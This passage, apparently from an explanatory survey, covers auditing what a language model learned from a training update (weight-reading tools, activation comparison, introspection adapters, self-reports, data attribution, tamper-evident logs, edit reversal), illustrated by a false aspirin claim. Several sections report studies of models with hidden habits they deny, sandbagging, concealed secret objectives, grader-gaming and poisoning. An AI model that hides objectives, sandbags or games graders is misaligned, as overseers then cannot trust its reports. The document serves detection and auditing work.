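A tool like this might learn what such answers usually look like without reading the weights. The developers checked for this with 181 adapters that were not used to train it. They measured its loss on the correct description, which was 1.80 when it received the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. Each token of the correct answer was therefore, on average, about 2.4 times as probable with the right adapter's directions as with another's. Another adapter's directions also raised the loss more than random vectors did, as one would expect if the LoRAcle uses its input.

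According to the model card, it reliably recovers the subject matter of the training but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name. For example, it might report that update three taught the model that ibuprofen is safe for children, when the update had made that claim about a different drug. The report would look harmless, since doctors do give children ibuprofen.

*LoRAcles* describes training the tool on up to 100,000 adapters. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success with models in which training changed all the weights. It also reports that the tool is prone to hallucination and picks up only the most salient changes. The hospital's third update consisted mostly of sound medical material, so the changes caused by a few pages about aspirin would probably not be among the most salient.

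Other researchers have trained language models to work out exactly what a small network computes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes one such system, Weight Oracles, which simulates small transformers with up to 99% accuracy but uses ordinary code for part of the calculation. Simulating a network is a stricter test of reading weights than summarising their subject, but these networks are tiny compared with a deployed language model.

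### Comparing a model's internal vectors

An auditor can also run the model before and after an update and compare its activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. *Watch the Weights* argues that methods based on activations often need text similar to the unknown training data. If a claim about aspirin changes the activations only when the text mentions aspirin, the auditor still has to guess that the claim is about aspirin.

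Minder and colleagues found that, for models trained on one narrow subject, unrelated text is enough. Their method works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and record the vectors at a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the old model's vector from the new one's and average the result at each position. Most of what is particular to each text cancels out, leaving a constant shift $\bar{\delta}$.
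3. Insert $\bar{\delta}$ into a short prompt that leads the model to name whatever the vector represents.
4. Add an enlarged $\bar{\delta}$ to the model's vectors while it answers ordinary requests, and see where its answers drift.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the third step produced words like "culinary". In the fourth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about the science of cake.

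The researchers gave these results to the same kind of GPT-5 agent, along with five prompts to try on the models. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models, and for 82% when it had the results but no prompts. The agent that had 50 prompts without the results identified it for 39%. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, which makes this test unusually close to the hospital's problem. However, for those models the agent could pass by naming only the general topic, such as baking advice. A higher grade required particular false facts, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees, and across all 33 models the agent reached one of the top two grades only 30% of the time.

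The constant shift seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training text is about cake, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake in every context. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the trained model's vectors that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the same part of the old model's vectors. The loss on the training texts rose. In two of the three models the loss on ordinary text fell, so the shift had been making those models worse at predicting text outside the training subject.

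This explanation also predicts when the method will fail. Mixing even one part of unrelated text into ten parts of training data weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed in equal parts, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. The false facts also weakened, markedly in one of the three models and less in the other two. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

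The hospital's monthly updates are closer to the mixed case. If the method found anything in update three, it would probably be a shift towards medicine in general. It would at least make sense to compare checkpoints two and three, because the difference between checkpoints two and ten would also include the effects of seven later updates. Minder and colleagues could still identify narrow training when they compared the final model with a version from before its chat training, but in their case the narrow training came last.

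### Asking the model

Language models can sometimes describe how training has changed them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, that included no description of it. The models could still describe the behaviour in some cases, and one trained on insecure code wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

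Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured this ability more finely. They trained models to make choices, such as between two apartments, using fixed, randomly chosen weights for features like natural light and quiet. Then they asked the models how much each feature mattered. The reported and learned weights correlated at about 0.5, so the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in what the models had learned. This is clearly better than chance but not good enough for an audit.

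Goel and colleagues tried to make such reports more dependable through training. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of copies of one model. The researchers fine-tune each copy $M_i$ on different material and write down the correct answer $y_i$ to a question $q_i$ about what it learned. They then train a single adapter $A$ that works with all of them:

$$\min_A \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(M_i \oplus A,\; q_i,\; y_i\right)$$

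The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the adapter's weights to the model's. The copies stay fixed and share one adapter, so the adapter can lower the loss on all of them only by making each copy's answer reflect what that copy has learned.

In one experiment, Goel and colleagues used the models with a topic hidden behind a code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with topics that were not in the training set. The adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 without access to the code. It still scored 4.66 when the topics were hidden behind an invisible character instead.

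In another experiment, each copy had trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. No story stated the headline in a single sentence. The adapter recovered the headline better than any of the alternatives, including having the model write a story and asking another model to summarise it. A headline is closer to a factual claim than a fondness for basketball is. But each copy had learned about only one event and would write about it whenever someone asked for a news story, so there was little to search through. The researchers also called an adapter trained for one of the two experiments "essentially useless" for the other.

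Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same idea with a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and a wider range of habits. One of the models used for training mentions tidal pools in any context, and another introduces extra errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. The researchers trained the adapter they tested on AuditBench using about 100 models in each of six categories of habit. They also added a second training stage, in which a language model graded the adapter's reports from 1 to 10 and the researchers trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

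On AuditBench, an AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden habit and succeeded if any guess was right. With the introspection adapter, it succeeded for 59% of models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the older tools for examining a model's internals. The 59% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the adapter's own reports, because the investigator had ten guesses and could also use what it learned from chatting with the model.

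In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained adapters on 520 copies of a smaller model and found that the adapters quickly memorised the copies. To get new training examples without further fine-tuning, they average the weights of two copies, which usually gives a model with some of both copies' habits, and use a combined description as the correct answer. This raised the share of individual reports that were correct on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20% (a relative gain of 31%). For the models that were hardest to read, the gain was only 0.36 points.

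### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter has a high rate of false positives. When a model has none of the hidden habits in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway. This is especially common with the original model, before any fine-tuning.

Their test on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, shows how much this matters. On two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, and that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned sandbagging. On comparable models that did not sandbag, 15.8% did. The difference is real evidence, but suppose that one audited model in twenty sandbags. A single report of sandbagging would then be right only about 10% of the time:

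$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.330}{0.05 \times 0.330 + 0.95 \times 0.158} \approx 0.10$$

Collecting many reports from the same model helps somewhat, but the reports aren't independent, because an adapter that produces a false report of a habit once may well produce it again.

The adapters also miss things. One test model had learned 52 habits, all of which served the hidden aim of scoring well with an automated grader. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim they shared. Habits were harder to detect when they were already present in the model used to build the adapter. For two such habits, reports were correct 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the habit was introduced later. The hospital would therefore do better to build its adapter around checkpoint two than around checkpoint ten, because every training copy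 of checkpoint ten would already contain the aspirin claim.

Anyone who controls a model's weights can make tools like these fail.

### Honesty about a claim the model takes to be true

A model may report what it has learned falsely, or not at all, either because it cannot put it into words or because it can but gives a different answer. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) addresses the second problem with self-report fine-tuning, which trains GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each conversation the model answers a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then states truthfully whether its answer was right.

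The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as sending a user a suspicious link, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When they asked about secret objectives afterwards, the untrained model always denied having one. The trained model reliably admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 and a false positive rate of at most 1%. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Further questions revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

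These scores are far better than those of the introspection adapters, but the task was easier in one important way. The secret objective was stated plainly in the model's instructions, which were still in its context window during questioning, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. The experiment shows that training can make a model more likely to disclose such an objective, but the researchers warn that the result may not hold for objectives acquired through training.

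In a follow-up experiment that is directly relevant to the hospital, they collected difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to correctly label these answers false, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. Much of it came back when they trained the model to label the answers true, in line with what it had apparently learned. So the method trains a model to report what it has learned, whether or not that is true. The hospital's model has learned that aspirin is safe for all children, and an honest report from it would repeat the claim without any sign that something is wrong, so someone who knows about Reye's syndrome still has to read the report.

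### Access or a learned self-description

A correct self-report doesn't prove that the model has examined what it learned. A person may correctly say "I'm stubborn" because they have noticed it in their own behaviour, or only because their family says so. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses "introspection" to mean privileged access, which is knowledge about itself that a model could not have derived from its training data alone. Shenoy and colleagues say they do not claim that their adapters achieve this.

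Some of their evidence suggests that the adapters draw on information already present in the model. On a model with 14 billion weights, an adapter with a single direction in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a full adapter. Adding one constant vector to the model's activations, the same for every model and every question, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Since one vector can't contain descriptions of hundreds of different habits, it probably puts the model into a state in which it reports something it could already represent. The results on new topics from Goel and colleagues also support this, since an adapter that had only learned a stock of descriptions would not have produced the right description for a new topic.

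Another explanation for much of the same data is that narrow training pushes a model towards its subject in every context. The model that learned the word "vermilion", for example, used it for skin and sand. A model that has become more likely to mention cake might well answer "cake" when asked what it has learned. The answer would be right, but it would be another effect of the training and not the result of any access to particular facts. Shenoy and colleagues tried to guard against such cues by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of their example models and by rewriting responses that stated a habit too openly. These steps make the explanation less likely for their adapters than for the earlier ones, but don't rule it out.

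Reports also depend on which models are used to train the adapter. When the researchers included in its training a large set of models with harmless roles, such as a medical expert who cares about safety, correct reports on one group of AuditBench habits fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The audited models had not changed. The adapter may have learned that most models are well behaved.

AuditBench shows that training can separate a model's self-description from its behaviour, because its models display a habit and deny having it. The opposite case would be a model that has learned to describe a habit it doesn't have. An adapter with real access ought to contradict that description. Another useful test would be to change the habit but not the model's description of it, and see whether the adapter's report changes.

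When the hospital is looking for false claims, an engineer can follow up a correct report whatever produced it. But a report that comes from a separate self-description would be poor evidence that an attempt to undo the aspirin claim had worked, because the report could disappear while the claim stays, or persist after the claim has gone.

### A behaviour, a fact and its source

Most successes so far have been in finding behaviours. A habit such as flattery shows up in a large share of a model's answers, and many training examples push the weights the same way, whereas a single fact affects few answers. The evidence that learned facts can be read from a model is weaker, and each result has a limitation. EditScope identifies the object of an edit but not its subject. The news-headline experiment gave each model only one event to learn about. Comparing activations usually finds the topic but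 not the false statement, and a LoRAcle may attach the statement to the wrong name.

A topic is still very useful to someone who had no idea where to look, so the tools are better suited to suggesting questions than to replacing them. If any of these tools pointed to children's medicines, the engineers could generate several hundred questions about them, ask checkpoints two and three, and have a pharmacist read the answers that changed. A false report would waste only the time needed to check it.

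Finding out where a model learned a claim is even harder. Goel and colleagues ask their models, "What topic have you been trained on?", and the correct answer describes the content of the training data, not its source. A model normally learns to predict the text of a page, so the page's supplier, file name and date leave a trace in the weights only if they appear in the text the model trains on. Even then, the model may not connect them with the claim.

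A report of what a model has learned can leave out the circumstances in which the model learned it. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in various ciphers. For seven of the nine, the adapter revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it did not reveal the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had read during training but had never learned to produce.

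If a tool finds the aspirin claim in the difference between checkpoints two and three, the engineers learn which update introduced it. They learn this from having saved both checkpoints, not from the model's output. To trace the claim to the pages it came from, they have to go back to the training material and work out which examples had the effect.

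## Tracing a claim to the data or update that taught it

Attribution means estimating which training examples or updates caused a given output. An example's effect is how much the output would have differed if the example had been absent from training. A page can therefore affect the hospital model's answer a lot without mentioning aspirin, or discuss aspirin at length and have no effect.

The question is ambiguous because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data produce different models if the program shuffles the examples differently. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that most methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average without the example. It instead estimates how one particular model would have behaved, holding the order of the examples and every other random choice fixed. The hospital needs the second estimate because it wants to explain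 the model it has.

Retraining the model without a page shows directly whether that page taught it the claim. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes doing this for a single row of one batch, using two pretraining runs that were identical except for that row. But this takes a full run for each example, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead.

### Influence functions

Statisticians worked out an estimate for simple models decades ago. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to large language models in 2023. The idea is to give each training example a multiplier on its loss. Ordinary training sets every multiplier to 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. The influence function measures how fast an output $f$ changes as the multiplier moves away from 1, then assumes that the change continues at the same rate down to 0. The predicted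 effect of removing example $z$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

- $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss at the finished weights. It measures how hard this example still pulls on the weights when training ends and all the examples' pulls cancel out.
- $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how strongly the training data resist a move in each direction, so its inverse converts the missing pull into a change in the weights.
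- $\nabla f(\theta)$ converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, which is also its output: a score for the aspirin claim, from 0 for "unsafe" to 1 for "safe". Three training pages teach 0 and one false page teaches 1. If each page's loss is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and what the page teaches, the total loss is lowest at the average, 0.25. The false page's gradient there is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Each page adds 1 to the curvature, so $H = 4$, and $\nabla f = 1$ because the output is the weight itself:

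$$\Delta f \approx 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-0.75) = -0.1875$$

The formula predicts that the score would fall to about 0.06 without the false page. Retraining on the other three pages gives a score of 0. The predicted drop is a quarter too small because the multiplier has more effect as it approaches 0.

Suppose there are 100 copies of every page. The score is still 0.25, but $H$ is 400, and the predicted effect of removing one false page shrinks to $-0.0019$. This prediction is almost exactly right, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the false pages hardly matter, when together they account for the entire score.

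In a real network, the main obstacle is the curvature matrix $H$. For a model with 4 billion weights, $H$ has 16 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Practical methods therefore approximate it. EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method that doesn't use the matrix. On an image classifier with 2 million weights, this method's accuracy was similar to EK-FAC's, but it took about five times as long.

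The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large networks generally don't reach. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, acknowledges that they don't strictly approximate retraining without an example. They more closely approximate adjusting the finished model while keeping its weights and outputs near their present values.

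### Following the training run

Other methods use the weights from during training as well as the final ones. TracIn, from 2020, adds up the effects that training on an example had at successive checkpoints:

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla f(\theta_t)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

This requires no curvature matrix, but it doesn't account for how later training changes a page's effect. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and takes one training step on each page, with a step size of 0.5. The false page comes first and moves the score to 0.5. Two sound pages then each halve the score, leaving it at 0.125. TracIn's formula gives the false page an effect of magnitude 0.5, but removing that page would lower the final score by only 0.125. If the false page had come last, removing it would have lowered the score by 0.5.

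MAGIC accounts for the later steps by working backwards from the output through the training run. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the output, and how the output depends on the weights before that step. In the one-weight model, the two sound pages each halved the false page's effect, so MAGIC gives 0.125. It calculates the rate of change exactly, but still extrapolates in a straight line from a small change in the multiplier.

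MAGIC scores every training example for one output in a single backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is a lot for someone who wants to explain thousands of answers, but perhaps acceptable for a hospital with one dangerous answer to explain. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a tiny change to the multipliers must not change the result drastically. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition until engineers modify them.

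### Searching for matching text

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this over trillions of tokens. It finds the longest passages of the output that occur word for word in the data and ranks the documents that contain them (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). The ranking uses BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

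A match proves that the words occur in the data, but not that the document caused the output. If the hospital's model writes "aspirin is safe for all children", the search might return a page containing the sentence "It is a myth that aspirin is safe for all children."

The search can also miss a source that uses different words. In the code study, renaming the variables broke long matches into short fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. *DataDignity* (2026) tested more flexible searches on nine language models. Its best method had a recall of 77.2% within the top ten results for plain queries, but 44.4% when the researchers disguised the wording. Every method had low recall on indirect prompts.

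### Tests against actual retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and record how an output changes. They predict the same change by adding up the method's scores for the removed examples. After repeating this for many random parts, they compute the rank correlation between the real and predicted changes, where 1 means the method put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship.

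Exact influence does very well on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data and reported a score of 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, using a low-rank adapter. For that model, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing.

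Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, checked exact influence against 300 retrained copies of a language model with 92 million weights, and it scored 0.995. They attributed outputs only to the 2,048 examples in a fine-tuning stage, so this doesn't show that the method works over a model's whole training history. They also tried to reduce the computation by estimating influence for 500 outputs from 100 backward passes, but the best result fell to 0.55.

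Some low scores reflect noise in the test itself. Most tests use random seeds, so retraining twice on the same data gives different outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive how this weakens the measured correlation:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of retrained models per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. On one image-classification task, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with five models per subset. Fixing all the random choices, as in the tests of exact influence, avoids this limit.

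High scores on random removals are limited evidence that a method suits the hospital's purpose, because a random 1% of the data rarely contains all the pages behind one fact. The test mostly measures small effects spread over many examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They measured how many of a fact's documents each method ranked at the top.

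With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Plain BM25 search did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive names and words that made keyword search unusually easy.

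Much of the failure came from the way these methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss $L$ is

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is an alternative loss without this shrinkage. If the hospital's model gives "safe" a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. The word that states the claim then counts for almost nothing, precisely because the model has learned it so well.

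In one setting, Yu and colleagues raised the recall of a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00 by switching to the alternative loss and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. They then tested the alternative loss on an older set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, the alternative loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is good evidence that the improved rankings pick out documents with a real effect, at least for single-token answers.

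Other results are more mixed. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best on all its tasks and that simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that, for GPT-2-type models retrained on controlled data, the examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

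Evidence from much larger models usually comes from weaker tests, because retraining models of that size takes too much compute. Even the grammar study needed 270 retrained models to check its influence scores on a model with 67 million weights. *LoRIF* (2026) applies attribution to a model with 70 billion weights and has another language model rate the top result's relevance. The ratings averaged 2.91 out of 5, but even a relevant page may have had no effect on the model.

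### What repeated updates add

The standard influence formula describes one finished training run on one pool of data, but the hospital's model has had ten updates in a fixed order. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions computed from the final model can't separate the effects of different training stages. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, had already extended the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to its pretraining data, but their method covers only two stages.

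An example's effect also depends on when it is measured. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) shows that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply during training and even change sign. A page on adult aspirin doses might therefore make the false claim more likely in month three but less likely in month eight, once the model has learned to distinguish adults from children.

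Comparing the answers of saved checkpoints is a quick first step, but it can point to the wrong update. Suppose update two raised the probability of "safe" from 5% to 45%, and update three raised it to 55%. The model's preferred answer changes at update three, although update two caused most of the increase. The engineers should compare probabilities as well as answers.

Some of the weight change during one update can even come from the previous update's data. Many training programs keep running averages of recent gradients, which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, describe as a form of memory outside the weights. With a typical decay factor of 0.9 per step, a gradient's share of the average halves about every seven steps. If engineers carry these averages over from update three, that update's pages will still influence the first steps of update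 four.

A claim may also have no single source. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an abstract example in which a model shows a behaviour if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2, plus at least one of groups 3 and 4. Suppose pages 1 and 2 both describe aspirin as an ordinary fever medicine, and pages 3 and 4 both state that ordinary fever medicines are safe for children. The model infers that aspirin is safe for children, though no page states it.

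Removing any one page has no effect. Removing pages 1 and 2 together eliminates the claim, as does removing pages 3 and 4, but removing pages 1 and 3 has no effect, and neither does removing pages 2 and 4. No set of individual scores can add up to these results. If eliminating the claim counts as 1 and no effect counts as 0, the first two pairs require the four scores to total 2, while the last two require them to total 0. To find pages that jointly taught a claim in this way, the engineers would have to test groups of pages, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of pages.

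Tracing the claim takes more steps if later updates include transcripts in which the model itself recommended aspirin. Attribution methods would credit such a transcript with reinforcing the claim, but because they treat the later data as fixed, they would give the false page no credit for having led to the transcript.

### Update logs

Engineers can avoid some of this work by keeping an update log during training that records which data went in, when, and how the weights changed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint's history afterwards, because repeating the training may not give the same result.

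Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, propose a record with five parts: an identifier, a description of the update, a hash of the weight difference, the hash of the previous record and the time. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. Each new hash depends on the one before it:

$$h_t = \text{Hash}\big(h_{t-1} \,\Vert\, \text{Hash}(\mu_t \,\Vert\, h_{\Delta\theta_t} \,\Vert\, t)\big)$$

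Here $\mu_t$ is the description, $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$ is the hash of the weight difference, $t$ is the time, and $\Vert$ means joining the pieces. If someone edits the record of update three, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in update four. In the researchers' test with adapters, the logging slowed training by 5.7%.

Such a chain shows if someone later alters the history, but it doesn't prove that the history was accurate to begin with. Li and colleagues assume that the provider carries out and logs its updates correctly. A provider could train on an unlisted page, log the resulting weight difference, and still have a valid chain. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a more detailed ledger that lists the document identifiers for each training step, but it also doesn't verify that training happened as recorded.

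Replaying the training is a stronger check. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes in advance. Replaying the log on the same kind of hardware and software reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in a language model exactly. An exact replay shows that the logged data and settings are enough to produce the model. Engineers could also use such a log to replay the training without a suspect page, which is useful both for attributing a claim and for removing data.

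*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way for outsiders who don't trust the developer to check training with less computation. The system signs a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with a hash of the data, and replays a random sample of the steps. Replaying 1% of the steps almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that matter in known poisoning attacks. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19%. A single undeclared page is harder to catch, because if it affected only one step, a 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including that step.

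The system can also certify that a given text was not in the training data. But a hash can't rule out a paraphrase, and the hospital's supplier may well have sent the same false claim in other words.

Even a perfect log doesn't show which of the recorded pages taught the claim. If update three contained forty pages about aspirin, all forty are candidates, and so is any other page from which the model might have inferred the claim. Logs are better for ruling sources out. For example, a page that first entered training in update six can't have taught a claim that checkpoint three already contained.

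A log can also store compressed gradients for each training example, for later attribution. In *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), recording them while training an adapter added 2.6% to the training time for a model with 1 billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. But gradient-based attribution was no better than simpler measures at finding deliberately planted or mislabelled examples, so the hospital couldn't rely on it alone to find the false pages.

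The engineers would do better to list suspect pages using the log and a keyword search, add any that an attribution method ranks highly, and rerun update three from checkpoint two without the whole group. If the claim disappears in several of these runs, but not in control runs that leave out a similar number of unrelated pages, the group contains something the model needed in order to learn the claim. If the claim remains, the engineers have missed a source, or an earlier update had already taught it.

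## Undoing a single update

Once the hospital's engineers know that the model learned the aspirin claim in update three, their options depend on what they kept. They may have the weight difference, the false pages or an older checkpoint, or they may have only the current model.

### Subtracting a saved weight difference

The easiest case is that someone notices the mistake before update four begins. If the engineers saved the weight difference $\Delta_3 = \theta_3 - \theta_2$, they compute

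$$\theta_3 - \Delta_3 = \theta_2$$

and have the old weights back, exactly except for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. This has the same effect as loading checkpoint two and the same drawback, since everything sound in update three goes too.

Subtraction is more useful when the saved difference contains only one claim, as with a ROME edit. Because that difference is rank-one, engineers need to save only one column and one row of numbers. For GPT-J, that is 20,480 numbers, compared with 67 million in the edited matrix.

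Engineers could keep an equally detailed record of ordinary training. Amnesiac unlearning, a method from 2021, saves the weight change from every training step and a list of the examples used in that step. To remove a page, engineers subtract the changes from the steps that used it, which also removes whatever the model learned from other pages in those steps. The main obstacle is storage, as Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Past*. They know of nobody who has tried the method on a large language model. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, would add 16 gigabytes to the log at every step, so 10,000 steps would fill 160 terabytes. Even with a complete log, once later training has built on a step, subtracting that step's change no longer gives the model that would have existed without it.

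### Editing the old fact back in

Engineers who didn't save the weight difference, but know which fact an editor changed, can run the editor again to change the fact back. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, without restoring any saved weights. In one case, they edited a model to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French, then edited it back to French.

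With ROME, the second edit made the original answer more probable than the false one again in 99.9% of cases on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With MEMIT, it did so in 98.9% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 99.7% on GPT-J. On reworded prompts, the rates were 96% to 98%. This test is fairly lenient because it compares only two answers, and a model can prefer "French" to "English" without having returned to its original state.

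In fact the two edits generally don't cancel, and ROME's formula explains why. Each edit adds (new value − current value)$\,a^{\top}$ to the matrix, where the vector $a$ depends on the key and the Wikipedia sample, and $a^{\top}k = 1$. Suppose the key is the same both times. The first edit makes it return $v_1$ and the second makes it return $v_2$, so the final matrix is

$$W + (v_1 - Wk)\,a^{\top} + (v_2 - v_1)\,a^{\top} = W + (v_2 - Wk)\,a^{\top}$$

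This equals the original $W$ only if $v_2 = Wk$, the value that the unedited model produced. ROME does not store that value. It searches for one that makes the model answer "French", and many values do. An engineer who had saved the vector $Wk$ before the first edit could have restored the matrix.

A model can score well after an edit is reverted by ordinary fine-tuning without having returned to its original state. Caddeo and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each false fact and then on the true one. After the false fact, the original answer was still more probable than the false one for only 10.2% of neighbouring subjects. After the revert, this rose to 99.3%, compared with 83.9% when the same model was reverted with ROME. However, the neighbours in this test share the original answer. Darrieux's neighbours, for example, are other French speakers, so a model that now answers "French"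 too often scores very well. Median perplexity supports this reading. It was 2.1% above the original model's after the false edit and 7.9% above it after the revert, so the second round of training moved the model further from the original.

ROME also broke the model in 0.4% of cases, pushing perplexity above 1,000, while MEMIT never did. In both models, the collapses came from editing the same four facts: the twin cities of Chicago and Moscow, and the locations of places called Arthur and Bay. Changing Arthur's location from Illinois to California raised the average perplexity to about 28,000, and trying to change it back raised it to about 18 million. For the two twin-city facts, the second edit lowered perplexity, but the model stayed broken.

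The researchers suggest that facts about places are unusually entangled with other facts. But all four prompts also begin with a one-word subject, which is where ROME takes its key from, and that might matter just as much. Whatever the cause, subtracting a saved difference would have repaired all four models.

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Alongside EditScope, Youssef and colleagues developed a reversal method for someone who has only the edited model. Since a ROME edit often dominates the largest pieces in the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix, the method deletes the $k$ largest and keeps the rest:

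$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The reversal method was tested on 310 ROME edits, one at a time. A reversal counted as successful if the model's next token was the same as before the edit.

| Model | Reversed after deleting one piece | Best reversal rate | Pieces deleted for best rate | False answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
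| Llama 3 | 5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

Deleting fifteen pieces from the edited Llama 3 matrix did no visible harm on six standard language tasks.

On GPT-J the false answer almost disappeared, yet one answer in five still differed from the original. A matrix with two pieces shows how this can happen. Suppose the original matrix multiplies the first entry of a key by 2 and the second by 1, and an edit adds 8 to the first number:

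$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

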